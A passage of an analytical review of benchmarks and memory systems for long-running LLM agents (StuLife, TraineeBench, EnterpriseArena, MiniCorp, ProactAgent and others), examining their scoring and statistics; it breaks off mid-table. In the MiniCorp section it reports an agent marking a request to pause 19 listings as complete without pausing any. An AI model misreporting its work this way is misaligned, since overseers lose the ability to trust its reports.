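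Agents often have the information they need to repair an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using the language model Claude to annotate each one. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or action. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents repair errors successfully.

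Checking for errors at each step can make very long chains of steps possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes. At 99% reliability per step without correction, the chance of a million correct steps would be effectively zero. In a simpler example, if a harness makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%.

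The million-step method works only if a correct answer is likely at each step and no wrong answer is more likely. Tasks in a simulated campus don't always meet that condition. An agent with no record of a lecture, for example, can only guess at the exam question, even if it tries three times. Checking also has to come before an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

### Clubs, advisors and the convergence point

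The strongest dependence between tasks in StuLife comes from how it marks club applications. The agent has to join five clubs, and a failed application voids all later tasks for that club. A similar rule applies to academic advisors. The agent completes five selection tasks, and a failed selection voids all later tasks with that advisor.

These chains are broad but shallow, since one application directly affects many tasks. Suppose the 140 club tasks consist of one application and 27 later tasks for each of five clubs, and an agent has an 80% chance of performing any of them correctly. The even split and the 80% are made up. Without the rule, the agent's expected average would be 80%. With the rule, it passes a later task only if it also got the application right, so its expected score on those tasks is $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%. A score of 64% on the later tasks could come from an agent that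 performs 80% of tasks correctly.

The rule also makes the average less stable. If the 135 later tasks were independent, the score of an agent expected to get 64% would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With the club rule, the standard deviation is about 15 points, because each failed application removes a fifth of the tasks at once. A researcher who treated the tasks as 135 independent results would be far too confident in a small difference between two models. They are closer to five independent results, and perhaps to one if the same misunderstanding spoils every application.

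Cai and colleagues intend the rule to test whether agents handle preconditions and cascading failures. It penalises agents that neglect a precondition but gives them no way to recover. A real student who wrote to the wrong address could apply again the next day, but an agent that does so in StuLife can no longer pass the club's tasks. The marking rule therefore builds in the formula's assumption that nobody repairs an error.

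Course registration ends with a shared timetable, which Cai and colleagues call a "convergence point". The timetable limits how much later tasks depend on earlier ones and makes the 416 course sessions comparable, at least among agents that registered correctly.

The drawback of comparability is that a good choice of courses can earn marks in the registration tasks but can't improve the rest of the term. A club application, however, can decide the result of dozens of tasks. StuLife's plain average therefore gives some early actions far more weight than others, for reasons that have little to do with their importance to a student. Cai and colleagues plan to add prerequisite chains in a later version, so that early results determine which advanced courses and research positions are open to the agent.

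### Tasks that compete for a working day

TraineeBench has far fewer tasks and gets its difficulty from competing demands. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) make an agent an intern at a company and give it two to six tasks in each of 50 scenarios. They wrote 181 templates by hand for tasks such as auditing transactions or planning an advertising campaign, and a program fills in random names, files and figures.

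The tasks have different deadlines, and some interrupt others. An agent in the middle of an audit may have to stop for a scheduled meeting and resume the audit afterward. Some assignments are announced only during a meeting, so an agent that misses the meeting may never learn about them. The instructions leave out essential information, such as a password or a manual, which the agent has to find in files or get from a simulated colleague.

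Fu and colleagues report two scores. The success rate counts completed tasks. The checkpoint score gives partial credit by averaging the share of checkpoints passed in each task:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{checkpoints passed in task } i}{\text{checkpoints in task } i}$$

Of the ten models tested, GLM-5, an open model from China, did best, with a 45% success rate and a checkpoint score of 0.72. The paper's text still lists Gemini-3-Flash as the best, at 35% and 0.63. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both completed 23% of the tasks, and Llama-4-Maverick completed 4%. The gap between success rate and checkpoint score means agents often did much of a task without finishing it. Depending on the task, an employer might find this partial work valuable or useless.

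The most active agent did not perform best. GLM-5 averaged 44 steps and 79 tool calls per scenario, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 90 steps and 232 calls, and GPT-5.1 averaged 23 steps. These scenarios require more actions than most StuLife tasks but cover much less simulated time than a term. A missed meeting can spoil only the few other tasks in its scenario, so the 50 scenarios provide many more separate tests of dependence between tasks than five clubs do.

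### Eleven simulated years

EnterpriseArena has the longest simulated time of these worlds and perhaps the simplest choices. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a consumer lender's finances for 132 months. The lender starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to gather information before it chooses to close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing.

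The difficulty comes from delay and uncertainty. An attempt to raise money may fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, between one and six months later. Debt is easier to obtain than equity but adds interest payments. If the company's cash ever falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives receives

$$\text{Score} = 5 \times \text{revenue in the last 12 months} + \text{cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{tool calls}.$$

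Han and colleagues tested eleven models and two experienced finance professionals.

| Who ran the finances | Runs that survived | Average score, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | 152.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 0 |

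Han and colleagues give an overall survival rate of 16%, although the rates for the eleven models average 19%. Survival of 16% over 132 months is equivalent to a geometric average of 98.6% per month, but most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. The economy follows the same course in every run, so the 132 months contain one decisive test, and preparation for it has to begin years earlier. The professionals built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, while most agents stayed near the original $15 million.

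The professionals needed few actions to do this. They closed the books in 94% of months and made about one tool call every five months, or roughly 26 over the eleven years. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B gathered a lot of information but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

The average scores are hard to interpret because they combine how often a company survived with how much it was worth if it did. GLM-5's average of $29.2 million comes from four failures and one run worth about $146 million, close to the professionals' average. Qwen3.5-9B survived in four of its five runs and averaged about $99 million in those four. It was clearly more dependable, but GLM-5's one surviving run is too little evidence to show which model builds the more valuable company.

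### A firm that carries its past with it

In MiniCorp, tasks depend on one another through the market. Zeng and colleagues ran every role in their online shop on GPT-5.6-Sol. Each week, the agents study the firm's data, exchange messages and propose decisions to a chief executive agent. Approved decisions take effect the following week, and the resulting changes in stock, sales and cash stay in the firm's records.

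Because Zeng and colleagues can restart the market from a saved moment, they can measure how long an event's effects last. In one comparison, products were out of stock for two weeks, but 59% of the lost sales came after they were available again, and sales in week 26 were still 36% below those in the comparison run. The marketplace ranks products partly by recent sales, so the shortage pushed them down the search results, where fewer customers saw them. After a four-week price cut, sales were 31% above those in the comparison run during the first four weeks back at normal prices.

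This is a more natural kind of dependence than StuLife's club rule. An early mistake makes later success harder but not impossible, and the firm can respond by advertising or changing its prices. The score then reflects both the original mistake and how well the firm recovers from it.

Advertising tests whether the agents will accept a loss now for a gain later. Zeng and colleagues ran the firm twice for 26 weeks from the same starting point. In one run, they told three of the agents to tolerate early advertising losses to learn about the market and build future sales. That firm spent about $1,700 on advertising, took in about $31,000 and had a gross profit of $1,913 after advertising costs. The firm without this advice spent about $50 on advertising, took in less than $200 and lost $7.

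The comparison covers only one pair of runs, and the profit figures leave out refunds, overheads and written-off stock. The successful firm was also given the central strategic idea, so the result is better evidence that the agents could follow a long-term strategy than that they could devise one.

The firm's work also carried over from week to week. Of 30,248 items in the agents' work queues, 58% were left unfinished from the week before, and only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. Zeng and colleagues consider this realistic, since employees rarely start a week with no unfinished work. But the high share could equally come from agents putting tasks off. In one case, an agent marked a request to pause 19 out-of-stock listings as complete without pausing any of them.

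In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues gave the firm ten kinds of problem, such as a supplier shipping many defective units, and ran each one twice, for eight weeks each time. The firm proposed and approved the expected action in 11 of the 20 runs and did part of what was needed in another four. Zeng and colleagues judged the action rather than the profit because eight weeks is too short for a correct fix to pay for itself. Judging the action gives a result sooner, but the designers must know the right response in advance, which Zeng and colleagues say is rarely possible in business.

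## What the agent remembers from one task to the next

For an early task to help with a later one, some information has to survive between them. It can survive in the prompt, in an external memory or in the model's weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts 218 papers by whether the memory is inside the model, such as in its weights, or outside it, such as in text records and searchable indexes. In a simulated campus or company, the agent can also leave information for itself in the simulated world, as a person does with a calendar.

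### From a lecture in week 2 to an exam in week 10

StuLife's midterm exams are in week 10 and have ten questions for each course. For example, a lecture in week 2 might introduce the invented rule about colours in project names, and a midterm question might then ask about the document from Project Bluefin.

If the harness kept the text of every earlier task in the prompt, the rule would stay there too, and the agent would only have to notice that it applies. The obstacle is the text's length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. StuLife's tasks average more than 5,000 tokens each, so a whole term comes to about seven million, though some of that is probably repeated instructions. GPT-5.2 could take in about 400,000 tokens at once, according to *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

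An external memory stores the lecture outside the prompt and retrieves only what seems relevant. In the simplest version, a program converts each stored text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. When a new task arrives, the program converts it the same way and copies the stored texts with the closest embeddings into the prompt. This could easily fail for Project Bluefin, because a question about a document's status resembles every lesson on document policy, and the only hint of a colour is the "blue" in the project's name.

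Developers would put the rule into the weights by training the model further on text that contains it. The agent could then apply the rule without looking it up, but training is expensive and may damage the model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on experience may also teach habits more readily than facts. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful attempts, its success rate on everyday campus tasks rose from 8.31% to 11.91%, but its exam accuracy stayed at 14.38%. One likely reason is that the model had succeeded at fewer than 1% of its lessons, so the training data contained little about lectures.

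Finally, the agent can save the rule in the simulated world, for example in the description of a calendar event. The entry remains even if the agent forgets it, but it is useful only if the agent reads it again. StuLife's calendar tool shows one date at a time. An agent that files the rule under the lecture date would need to know that date to find the rule in week 10, so the exam date would be a better choice.

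A long-running agent's memory needs to do more than save and find facts. *Harness the Memory* (2026) also lists replacing outdated facts, resolving contradictions, condensing long records and deleting information, among other operations. The four benchmarks it compares each test only some of these. On StuLife's campus, an agent that relies on a course's popularity figures from the first registration could waste a priority pass in the second, because the figures have changed.

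### The stateless protocol

In StuLife's standard test, each task starts with a fresh prompt, the harness provides no external memory, and the weights don't change. Cai and colleagues call this a stateless approach. The agent carries over only what it has saved with the campus tools, such as the calendar or the draft timetable. The draft timetable holds only courses and passes, and the agent can send email but can't read it, so the calendar is the only obvious place to save a fact from a lecture.

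The agent may not realise that it needs to save anything. Its basic instructions include how to format an action and the need to be in the right place at the right time, but they leave out the fact that it will lose its record of each task, so the agent has to guess this.

The protocol gives every model the same starting point and shows what a model can do without accumulated experience. It is a poor predictor of how well agents perform when their harnesses store notes for them.

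### What the retention rate measures

Cai and colleagues define the *long-term retention rate* as the success rate on tasks that require past knowledge, such as information from more than a week earlier. They mark 554 of the 1,284 tasks as needing long-term memory: all 160 exam questions, 152 lessons and 242 everyday campus tasks.

Under the stateless protocol, a model has no memory for this rate to measure, as the paper acknowledges. To succeed, the agent has to recognise that a piece of information will matter, save it with a suitable tool and later think to look it up. A low rate therefore doesn't show which of these steps failed.

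Grok 4 had the highest retention rate of the models in the 2025 paper, 10.65%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 8.30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.04% and GPT-5 6.50%, while Llama-3.1-8B came last with 3.30%. The students who provided the human baseline reached 84.91%.

Most of the models' successes were exam questions. Nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 554, and GPT-5's 6.50% is 36 tasks. GPT-5 answered 27 exam questions correctly and succeeded at only nine of the other 394 tasks. Of Qwen3-8B's 24 successes, 23 were exam questions.

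Each exam question has four options, so an agent can guess. It has to go to a classroom for the midterms but can take the finals online from anywhere. An agent that missed every midterm and guessed on all 80 final questions would get about 20 right, for a retention rate of 3.6%. The 2025 models answered between 17 and 30 exam questions correctly. The lowest retention rates are therefore close to what guessing would produce, and small differences between them are not evidence of better memory. Grok 4 is an exception, since 29 of its 59 successes came from outside the exams.

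### Adding memory to one model

To find out how much memory helps, Cai and colleagues kept the model the same and changed what they gave it. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version received a prompt about managing time and planning ahead, and another received step-by-step recipes for particular skills. Four more versions had an external memory:

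- Plain retrieval finds the most similar records of earlier tasks and copies them into the prompt unedited.
- Graph retrieval first organises the records as a network of connected items.
- MemoryBank lets the model call up and update its stored memories.
- MemGPT lets the model manage its own memory and decide when to consult it.

The last version combined memory, skills and planning. The table gives the results. Its first column of figures shows StuGPA, a mark out of 100 that also counts attendance and conduct.

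| Added to Qwen3-235B | StuGPA | Retention rate | Everyday campus tasks | Exam questions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.03 | 5.42% | 10.34% | 16.88% | 8.52% |
| Planning prompt | 16.90 | 5.96% | 10.34% | 16.88% | 9.58% |
| Skill prompt | 17.28 | 6.86% | 15.28% | 17.50% | 10.76% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.98 | 4.69% | 5.84% | 16.25% | 5.54% |
| Graph retrieval | 15.34 | 4.87% | 10.11% | 16.25% | 7.88% |
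| MemoryBank | 17.64 | 5.96% | 12.36% | 20.00% | 9.58% |
| MemGPT | 19.99 | 6.86% | 13.03% | 23.75% | 11.08% |
| Memory, skills and planning | 21.07 | 9.39% | 17.75% | 25.63% | 13.74% |

With plain retrieval, the model answered only one fewer exam question correctly, but its success rate on everyday campus tasks fell by almost half. The old records apparently interfered with tasks that the model could otherwise do.

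MemGPT answered 38 exam questions correctly, 11 more than the model without memory. This is the strongest evidence in the table that an external memory helped with facts from lectures, but it is still weak. Cai and colleagues report no error margins, and if the questions were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about seven questions.

MemGPT has the same retention rate as the skill prompt, which has no memory store. All 38 of MemGPT's successes were exam answers, and it failed the other 394 memory tasks. The skill prompt also had 38 successes, ten of them outside the exams. The retention rate can thus rise when an agent carries out tasks better, even if it remembers nothing more.

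The combined version scored higher than GPT-5 (17.90), which had none of these aids. Cai and colleagues attribute the result to synergy between planning, skills and memory. The StuGPA figures don't show this, because the separate gains from MemGPT, the skill prompt and the planning prompt add up to 6.08 points, while the combination gained 5.04. On the retention rate, the combination's gain was slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains, by three tasks.

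They also tried two methods that let Qwen3-235B learn from its own attempts without changing its weights. Agent Workflow Memory, which saves the steps of successful runs for reuse, raised StuGPA to 17.81 and cut the average turns per task from 16.95 to 13.96. With Reflexion, the model writes comments on what went wrong and reads them before later attempts, which raised StuGPA only to 16.18. Neither method improved the exam results, as one would expect, since both store ways of working rather than the content of lectures.

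### Why retrieval can make an agent worse

Retrieval can fail because the memory system has discarded a necessary detail, because the search returns the wrong records, or because irrelevant records distract the model. Zhao and colleagues separated the first two causes with questions about BabyAI, a small grid world. When they gave a model exactly the log entries that contained the answer, it answered 46% of the questions correctly. When they replaced these entries with MemoryBank's processed version of them, accuracy fell to 27%, so the processing caused much of MemoryBank's loss in accuracy. HippoRAG2, a retrieval system that links related facts, kept more of the detail, and the model scored 37% with its version of the entries. Accuracy fell to 21% when HippoRAG2 had to find the entries itself.

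Summaries suit ordinary conversation, which is repetitive, but an agent's log is denser. If a summary includes the fact that the student "reserved a library seat" but omits the seat number, the agent may be unable to use its own reservation.

For StuLife, Cai and colleagues blame distraction, because plain retrieval fills the prompt with unfiltered records and language models tend to perform worse with long prompts. The records themselves may also be a problem. Qwen3-235B failed more than 90% of tasks without added memory, so a store of all its runs would consist mostly of failures. A model that imitates the most similar earlier run would usually imitate a mistake and add another failed run to the store. Agent Workflow Memory avoids this by keeping only successful runs.

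A memory system that does well in one test may do badly in another. Zhao and colleagues wrote 2,496 questions about logs of agents at work on websites, software, databases and games. Qwen3-32B answered 52% of them correctly with the whole log in its prompt, 42% with plain retrieval and 33% with MemGPT, whereas in StuLife MemGPT did better than plain retrieval. Their own system, which records what caused each change and can fall back on keyword search, reached 57%. These logs average 57,000 tokens, so they fit into a prompt far more easily than a StuLife term does.

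### Learning when to look something up

Most memory systems retrieve at fixed moments, such as the start of a task or every step. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to retrieve. Their system, ProactAgent, treats retrieval as an action the agent can take, like walking or sending an email. It stores facts and past episodes separately from lessons about what worked, what failed and why one attempt went better than another.

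The training relies on being able to rewind the simulated world. Whenever the agent retrieves something, the system also returns to the same moment and lets the agent continue without retrieval. It then compares the two continuations:

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}) + \lambda\,\frac{T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}}{T_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward from the task, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda$ determines how much speed matters. The agent receives a bonus if $\Delta$ is positive and an equal penalty if it is negative. Suppose both continuations succeed, in 9 steps with retrieval and 12 without. The rewards cancel out and $\Delta = 0.25\lambda$, so the agent receives the bonus. If the run with retrieval had taken 13 steps, the agent would have received the penalty. The agent also loses reward for repeating a query.

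Cai, Li and colleagues built ProactAgent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On StuLife, the plain model succeeded at 2.56% of tasks and had a StuGPA of 6.33, while ProactAgent reached 12.35% and 19.26. The best alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with Reflexion, reached 9.37% and 13.51. It therefore achieved about 70% of ProactAgent's improvement in success rate without learned retrieval.

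In another experiment, the researchers removed part of ProactAgent's memory store. The agent succeeded at 11.68% of StuLife's tasks with only facts and episodes, and at 10.74% with only lessons about how to act. In two other simulated worlds, one for science experiments and one for household chores, the lessons were slightly more useful. This contrast fits StuLife's design, in which many tasks depend on details from earlier ones, but the difference on StuLife is only about nine tasks.

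ProactAgent's success rate is the same as GPT-5's in the 2025 results, but GPT-5 had no memory and no training on the campus. ProactAgent kept updating its weights during the test, and a larger model wrote the lessons in its store. The method also needs a world that can be restored exactly, so it couldn't be used for training at a real university, where actions such as sending an email can't be undone to try an alternative. ProactAgent's scores, from April 2026, seem to be the newest published for StuLife, but they come from a small model and don't indicate how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

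### How to calculate the value of experience

ProactAgent's comparison estimates the value of a single retrieval. Cai and colleagues define the value of everything an agent has learned so far in a similar way:

$$V(\mathcal{K}^{(i-1)}, \mathcal{T}^{(i)}) = J(\mathcal{T}^{(i)}, \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{K}^{(i-1)})) - J(\mathcal{T}^{(i)}, \pi_0)$$

$J$ is the agent's performance on task $\mathcal{T}^{(i)}$. The first term is its performance with the knowledge $\mathcal{K}^{(i-1)}$ from all earlier tasks, and the second is its performance without any. If an agent books the right library seat 52% of the time with its experience and 40% without, the value of that experience is 12 percentage points. The value can be negative. For StuGPA over the whole term, it is 3.96 points for MemGPT and −5.05 for plain retrieval.

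*Backward transfer* measures whether later learning helps or harms earlier skills:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(s_k^{\text{now}} - s_k^{\text{then}}\right)$$

Here $s_k^{\text{then}}$ is the agent's score on task $k$ just after learning it, and $s_k^{\text{now}}$ is its score on that task after learning all $n$ tasks. Suppose an agent learns to book seats, then write emails, then plan routes.

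| Skill | Score just after learning it | Score after learning all three |
|---|---|---|
| Booking seats | 60 | 50 |
| Writing emails | 50 | 54 |

Booking has lost 10 points and email has gained 4, so backward transfer is $(-10 + 4)/2 = -3$. Because the gain in email partly masks the loss in booking, Cai and colleagues also define a forgetting measure, which compares each final score with the agent's best score on that skill. If the best scores were 60 and 54, forgetting would be $(10 + 0)/2 = 5$.

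The main StuLife results include neither figure. Measuring either would mean retesting the agent on earlier tasks, and by then the simulated term has moved on. Tracking the forgetting measure over the whole term would take more than 800,000 extra tests, because every earlier task would have to be repeated after each new one.

### Separating memory from general ability

A high score on a long sequence of tasks may come from a capable model that learns nothing along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, address this by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. They report the difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

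$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experience}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A stronger system that averages 0.80 with or without experience has a gain of zero.

Each of the six problem sets contains a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on the problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews, where the table names are unhelpful and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned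 becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after being told their answers were wrong.

They compared systems that keep the whole history in the prompt with systems that write notes or use a dedicated memory.

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad | Gain with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
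| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Most of their comparisons support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better with a notepad. The error margins run from about 3 to 9 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The result also depends on the length of the test. Each sequence has at most 90 problems, few enough for the history to fit into the prompt, but the history of a StuLife term would not fit. ACE, a memory system that keeps a growing playbook of advice, cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as GPT-5.4 with its full history.

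The gain can be divided into stability and plasticity. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has only older experience to use. *Plasticity* is the gain on the problems that follow, when it can learn from new feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, while the same model with its full history adapted faster. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to one version of the environment.

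*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds the model fixed and changes only its memory. When a run exceeds 100 messages or 32,000 tokens, a memory module replaces the older part with a summary. The *memory gain* is the success rate with this module minus the success rate without it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 42.8% of coding tasks with or without the module, while the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, fell by 3.2 percentage points with it. In customer-service conversations, the module raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.0% to 58.7%. In tasks on websites, a more structured summary raised the same model's success rate from 34.3% to 38.6%. Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily an agent can recover what the summary leaves out, since a coding agent can open the file again but a customer-service agent can't replay the conversation.

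The same explanation applies to StuLife. The agent can look up a reservation or a course registration on the campus later, but it can't go back to a lecture once the task ends. This would explain why MemGPT improved exam accuracy by about seven percentage points but success on everyday campus tasks by less than three.

The 8.7-point gain in conversations is much less convincing because the baseline varied by almost as much between two comparisons on the same 288 tasks. Without memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 50.0% of the time in the first comparison and 57.6% in the second, which used a different kind of summary. Xu and colleagues also point out that the module changes what the agent does next, so the gain doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

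Memory tests have to prevent models from answering from general knowledge, as StuLife does with its invented rules. For a set of research questions, Xu and colleagues replaced the real names, numbers and dates with fictional ones. Without any memory of the documents, leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 on the original questions and almost zero after the replacement.

### How the order of tasks changes the result

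An agent's experience depends on the order of its tasks. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four memory systems the same 50 tasks in two orders. One system, Clin, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. Some of this difference may be chance, because there were only 50 tasks and three runs per order. But StuLife uses a single task order for every agent, so its ranking of memory systems could also be specific to that order.

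Yang and colleagues then controlled the order of the tasks. To find out whether one task helps with another, they showed a model the first task as a worked example and measured whether it did better on the second. Three models voted on each pair. This let them build sequences in which 70% of the tasks were expected to help with a chosen *probe* task, and others in which 70% were expected to interfere with it. The agent meets the probe at the start, again after five helpful tasks, and then every 6 to 12 tasks over the next 100. It never stores anything from the probe, so changes in its probe score come from the other tasks. Repeating one probe requires far fewer tests than returning to every earlier task.

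One study tested eight memory systems, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On programming tasks, four of the eight had a lower average score than the same model without memory, in both kinds of task sequence. No system was best at both programming and tool use. Systems that kept detailed records did better on programming, where each task takes a single reply, while systems that condensed their experience into general rules or workflows did better on tool use over several turns.

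Systems that learned quickly didn't always retain what they learned. In sequences of mostly interfering tasks, HippoRAG-v2 raised the programming probe score by an average of 7.03 points from the starting score, more than any other system. But its forgetting, measured from the score after the five helpful tasks, was 16.15 points. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, gained almost as much, 6.73 points, and its forgetting was only 7.90 points.

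These forgetting figures overstate the lasting loss. Yang and colleagues count only the drops when they measure forgetting and only the rises when they measure backward transfer, so a score that merely fluctuates raises both measures. HippoRAG-v2's rises averaged 5.99 points, which makes its net loss about 10 points. AutoSkill's rises almost cancelled its drops.

Recent experience mattered most. In shorter sequences, the systems did five interfering tasks and then five helpful ones, and seven of the eight had a higher probe score after the helpful tasks than before them. In the opposite order, five of the eight lost part of what they had gained from the helpful tasks. An agent on a simulated campus might therefore do worse in an exam after a week of unrelated club work than after a week of revision, even with the same lectures in its memory.

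Yang and colleagues reduced the interference by adding a filter that judges each retrieved item against the current task and passes it on in full, shortens it to general advice or leaves it out. Forgetting decreased for all three systems they tried, in both kinds of task and both kinds of sequence. However, AutoSkill's average score on programming tasks fell by 2 to 3 points, perhaps because the filter also removed useful advice.

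## Acting without being told to

Saving a lecture time helps an agent only if it later looks the time up and goes to the lecture, perhaps without being told to. *Initiative* means starting a needed action without an instruction at that moment. Researchers use the word, or "proactivity", for at least four abilities. An agent can have one without the others, so an initiative score is hard to interpret unless it is clear which ability the test requires.

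### Four abilities at eight in the morning

Suppose a simulated student has a lecture at 8:00 across campus. When a new task begins, the agent reads only the day and the time.

| Ability | What it would mean at 8:00 |
|---|---|
| Responding to a cue | The agent treats the announcement as a reason to find out what is due |
| Remembering an intention until its time comes | The agent recalls, or finds in its own notes, that it planned to attend the lecture |
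| Noticing an obligation nobody has pointed out | Nobody has mentioned the lecture, but the agent works out from its course registration that it should be there |
| Choosing its own goals | The agent decides for itself what to do with the morning, such as starting a study group |

StuLife's version of this task mainly tests the first two abilities. The lecture is part of a schedule the student has already learned about, so there is no hidden obligation to discover. Under the stateless protocol the agent can't remember the schedule, so it has to be stored in the calendar, and the agent has to think of looking there. Cai and colleagues also want agents to set their own goals, but each StuLife task has one correct outcome, so an agent that chose to do something else at 8:00 would fail.

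The task is also easier than real punctuality in one respect, because StuLife's harness prompts the model at exactly the right moment, while a person has to notice that it is nearly eight. A language model does nothing until a program sends it text, so designers of any such test have to decide what will prompt the agent and how much the prompt will reveal.

*PM-Bench* (2026) tests *prospective memory*, psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. It separates this from monitoring, which means checking sources that the agent sees only if it queries them. Agents can fail at either. In one run, GPT-5.4 did what was in plain view but missed a required action that it had learned about on an earlier day.

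### StuLife's Proactive Initiative Score

The *Proactive Initiative Score* is an agent's success rate on tasks it has to start by itself from an existing schedule. Cai and colleagues mark 628 StuLife tasks as requiring self-motivation: all 486 lessons and 142 campus tasks, such as booking a library seat at half past four on a Saturday two weeks away.

GPT-5 scored highest of the models in the 2025 paper, at 4.68%. Grok 4 scored 4.50% and DeepSeek-R1 3.96%, while three model configurations, including Qwen3-8B, scored 0.54%. The students in the human baseline scored 88.13%. The 2026 ProactAgent experiments don't update these figures, because Cai, Li and colleagues report only the success rate and StuGPA for StuLife.

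The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 556 tasks, not 628. GPT-5's initiative score is equivalent to 26 tasks, one more than Grok 4's. GPT-5 also succeeded at exactly 26 lessons, all of which count towards initiative, so it apparently completed none of the scheduled campus tasks. Grok 4 succeeded at 16 lessons and nine other tasks.

To complete a lesson successfully, an agent must at least enter it in its calendar when it hears about it, check the calendar when the time comes, walk to the right room, and answer a question correctly. If these four steps were independent and equally reliable, an agent that managed each one 47% of the time would score about 4.9%, slightly more than GPT-5. A low score therefore doesn't mean that agents almost never act on their own. Attendance alone would be a better measure of initiative, but Cai and colleagues report it only as a component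 of StuGPA.

The lesson questions are rarely the obstacle. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of them correctly when Cai and colleagues gave it the relevant course material and removed the need to schedule or attend anything. This shows that the difficulty lies in getting the right information where it is needed, when it is needed, but it doesn't show which step fails.

### Missing motivation or missing information

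Cai and colleagues conclude that models "completely lack the intrinsic drive and autonomy that define human agency". Their main evidence is that agents often don't check their schedules when told it is 8:00, whether or not they have entered the 8:00 event. They don't report how often each case occurs, and three of the failures they describe in detail have more ordinary explanations.

In the first, a welcome message tells the agent about two courses that meet every day in week 0, one of which meets again every day in week 19. Each of the 35 sessions needs its own calendar entry. The agent entered only the sessions for the first Monday and declared the task finished. From Tuesday on, it would have found no classes in its calendar even if it had checked faithfully.

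In the second case, the harness gave the time as 16:00 on Sunday, when a student handbook session was due to start. The agent decided to get to know important documents and listed the handbook's chapters, but it failed to connect the time with the class. Cai and colleagues call this a lack of self-motivation, although the agent had set itself a goal and acted on it without being asked.

The third agent did remember to check its calendar at the right time, but it had taken poor notes. On Wednesday it learned that it had to complete a walk past five places at 8:15 the next morning, and it put "Campus Challenge" in its calendar without listing the places. When it opened the calendar on Thursday, it found only the title and set off for the campus centre to find out more.

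The instructions may also be part of the problem. The basic prompt tells the agent to be in the right place at the right time, but it doesn't explain that a message giving only the time is a signal to check the calendar. A person with no memory of the term who read only "It is 8:00" might not look for a calendar either.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on Qwen3-235B. Their planning prompt includes instructions to record every commitment and give each session of a recurring class its own entry, but none to check the calendar later. The skill prompt includes advice to look at the schedule whenever the agent checks the clock. The combined version includes both kinds of advice and adds the MemGPT memory system. The numbers of tasks in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

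| Prompt | Advice to record commitments | Advice to check the schedule | Initiative score | Lessons completed | Other scheduled tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
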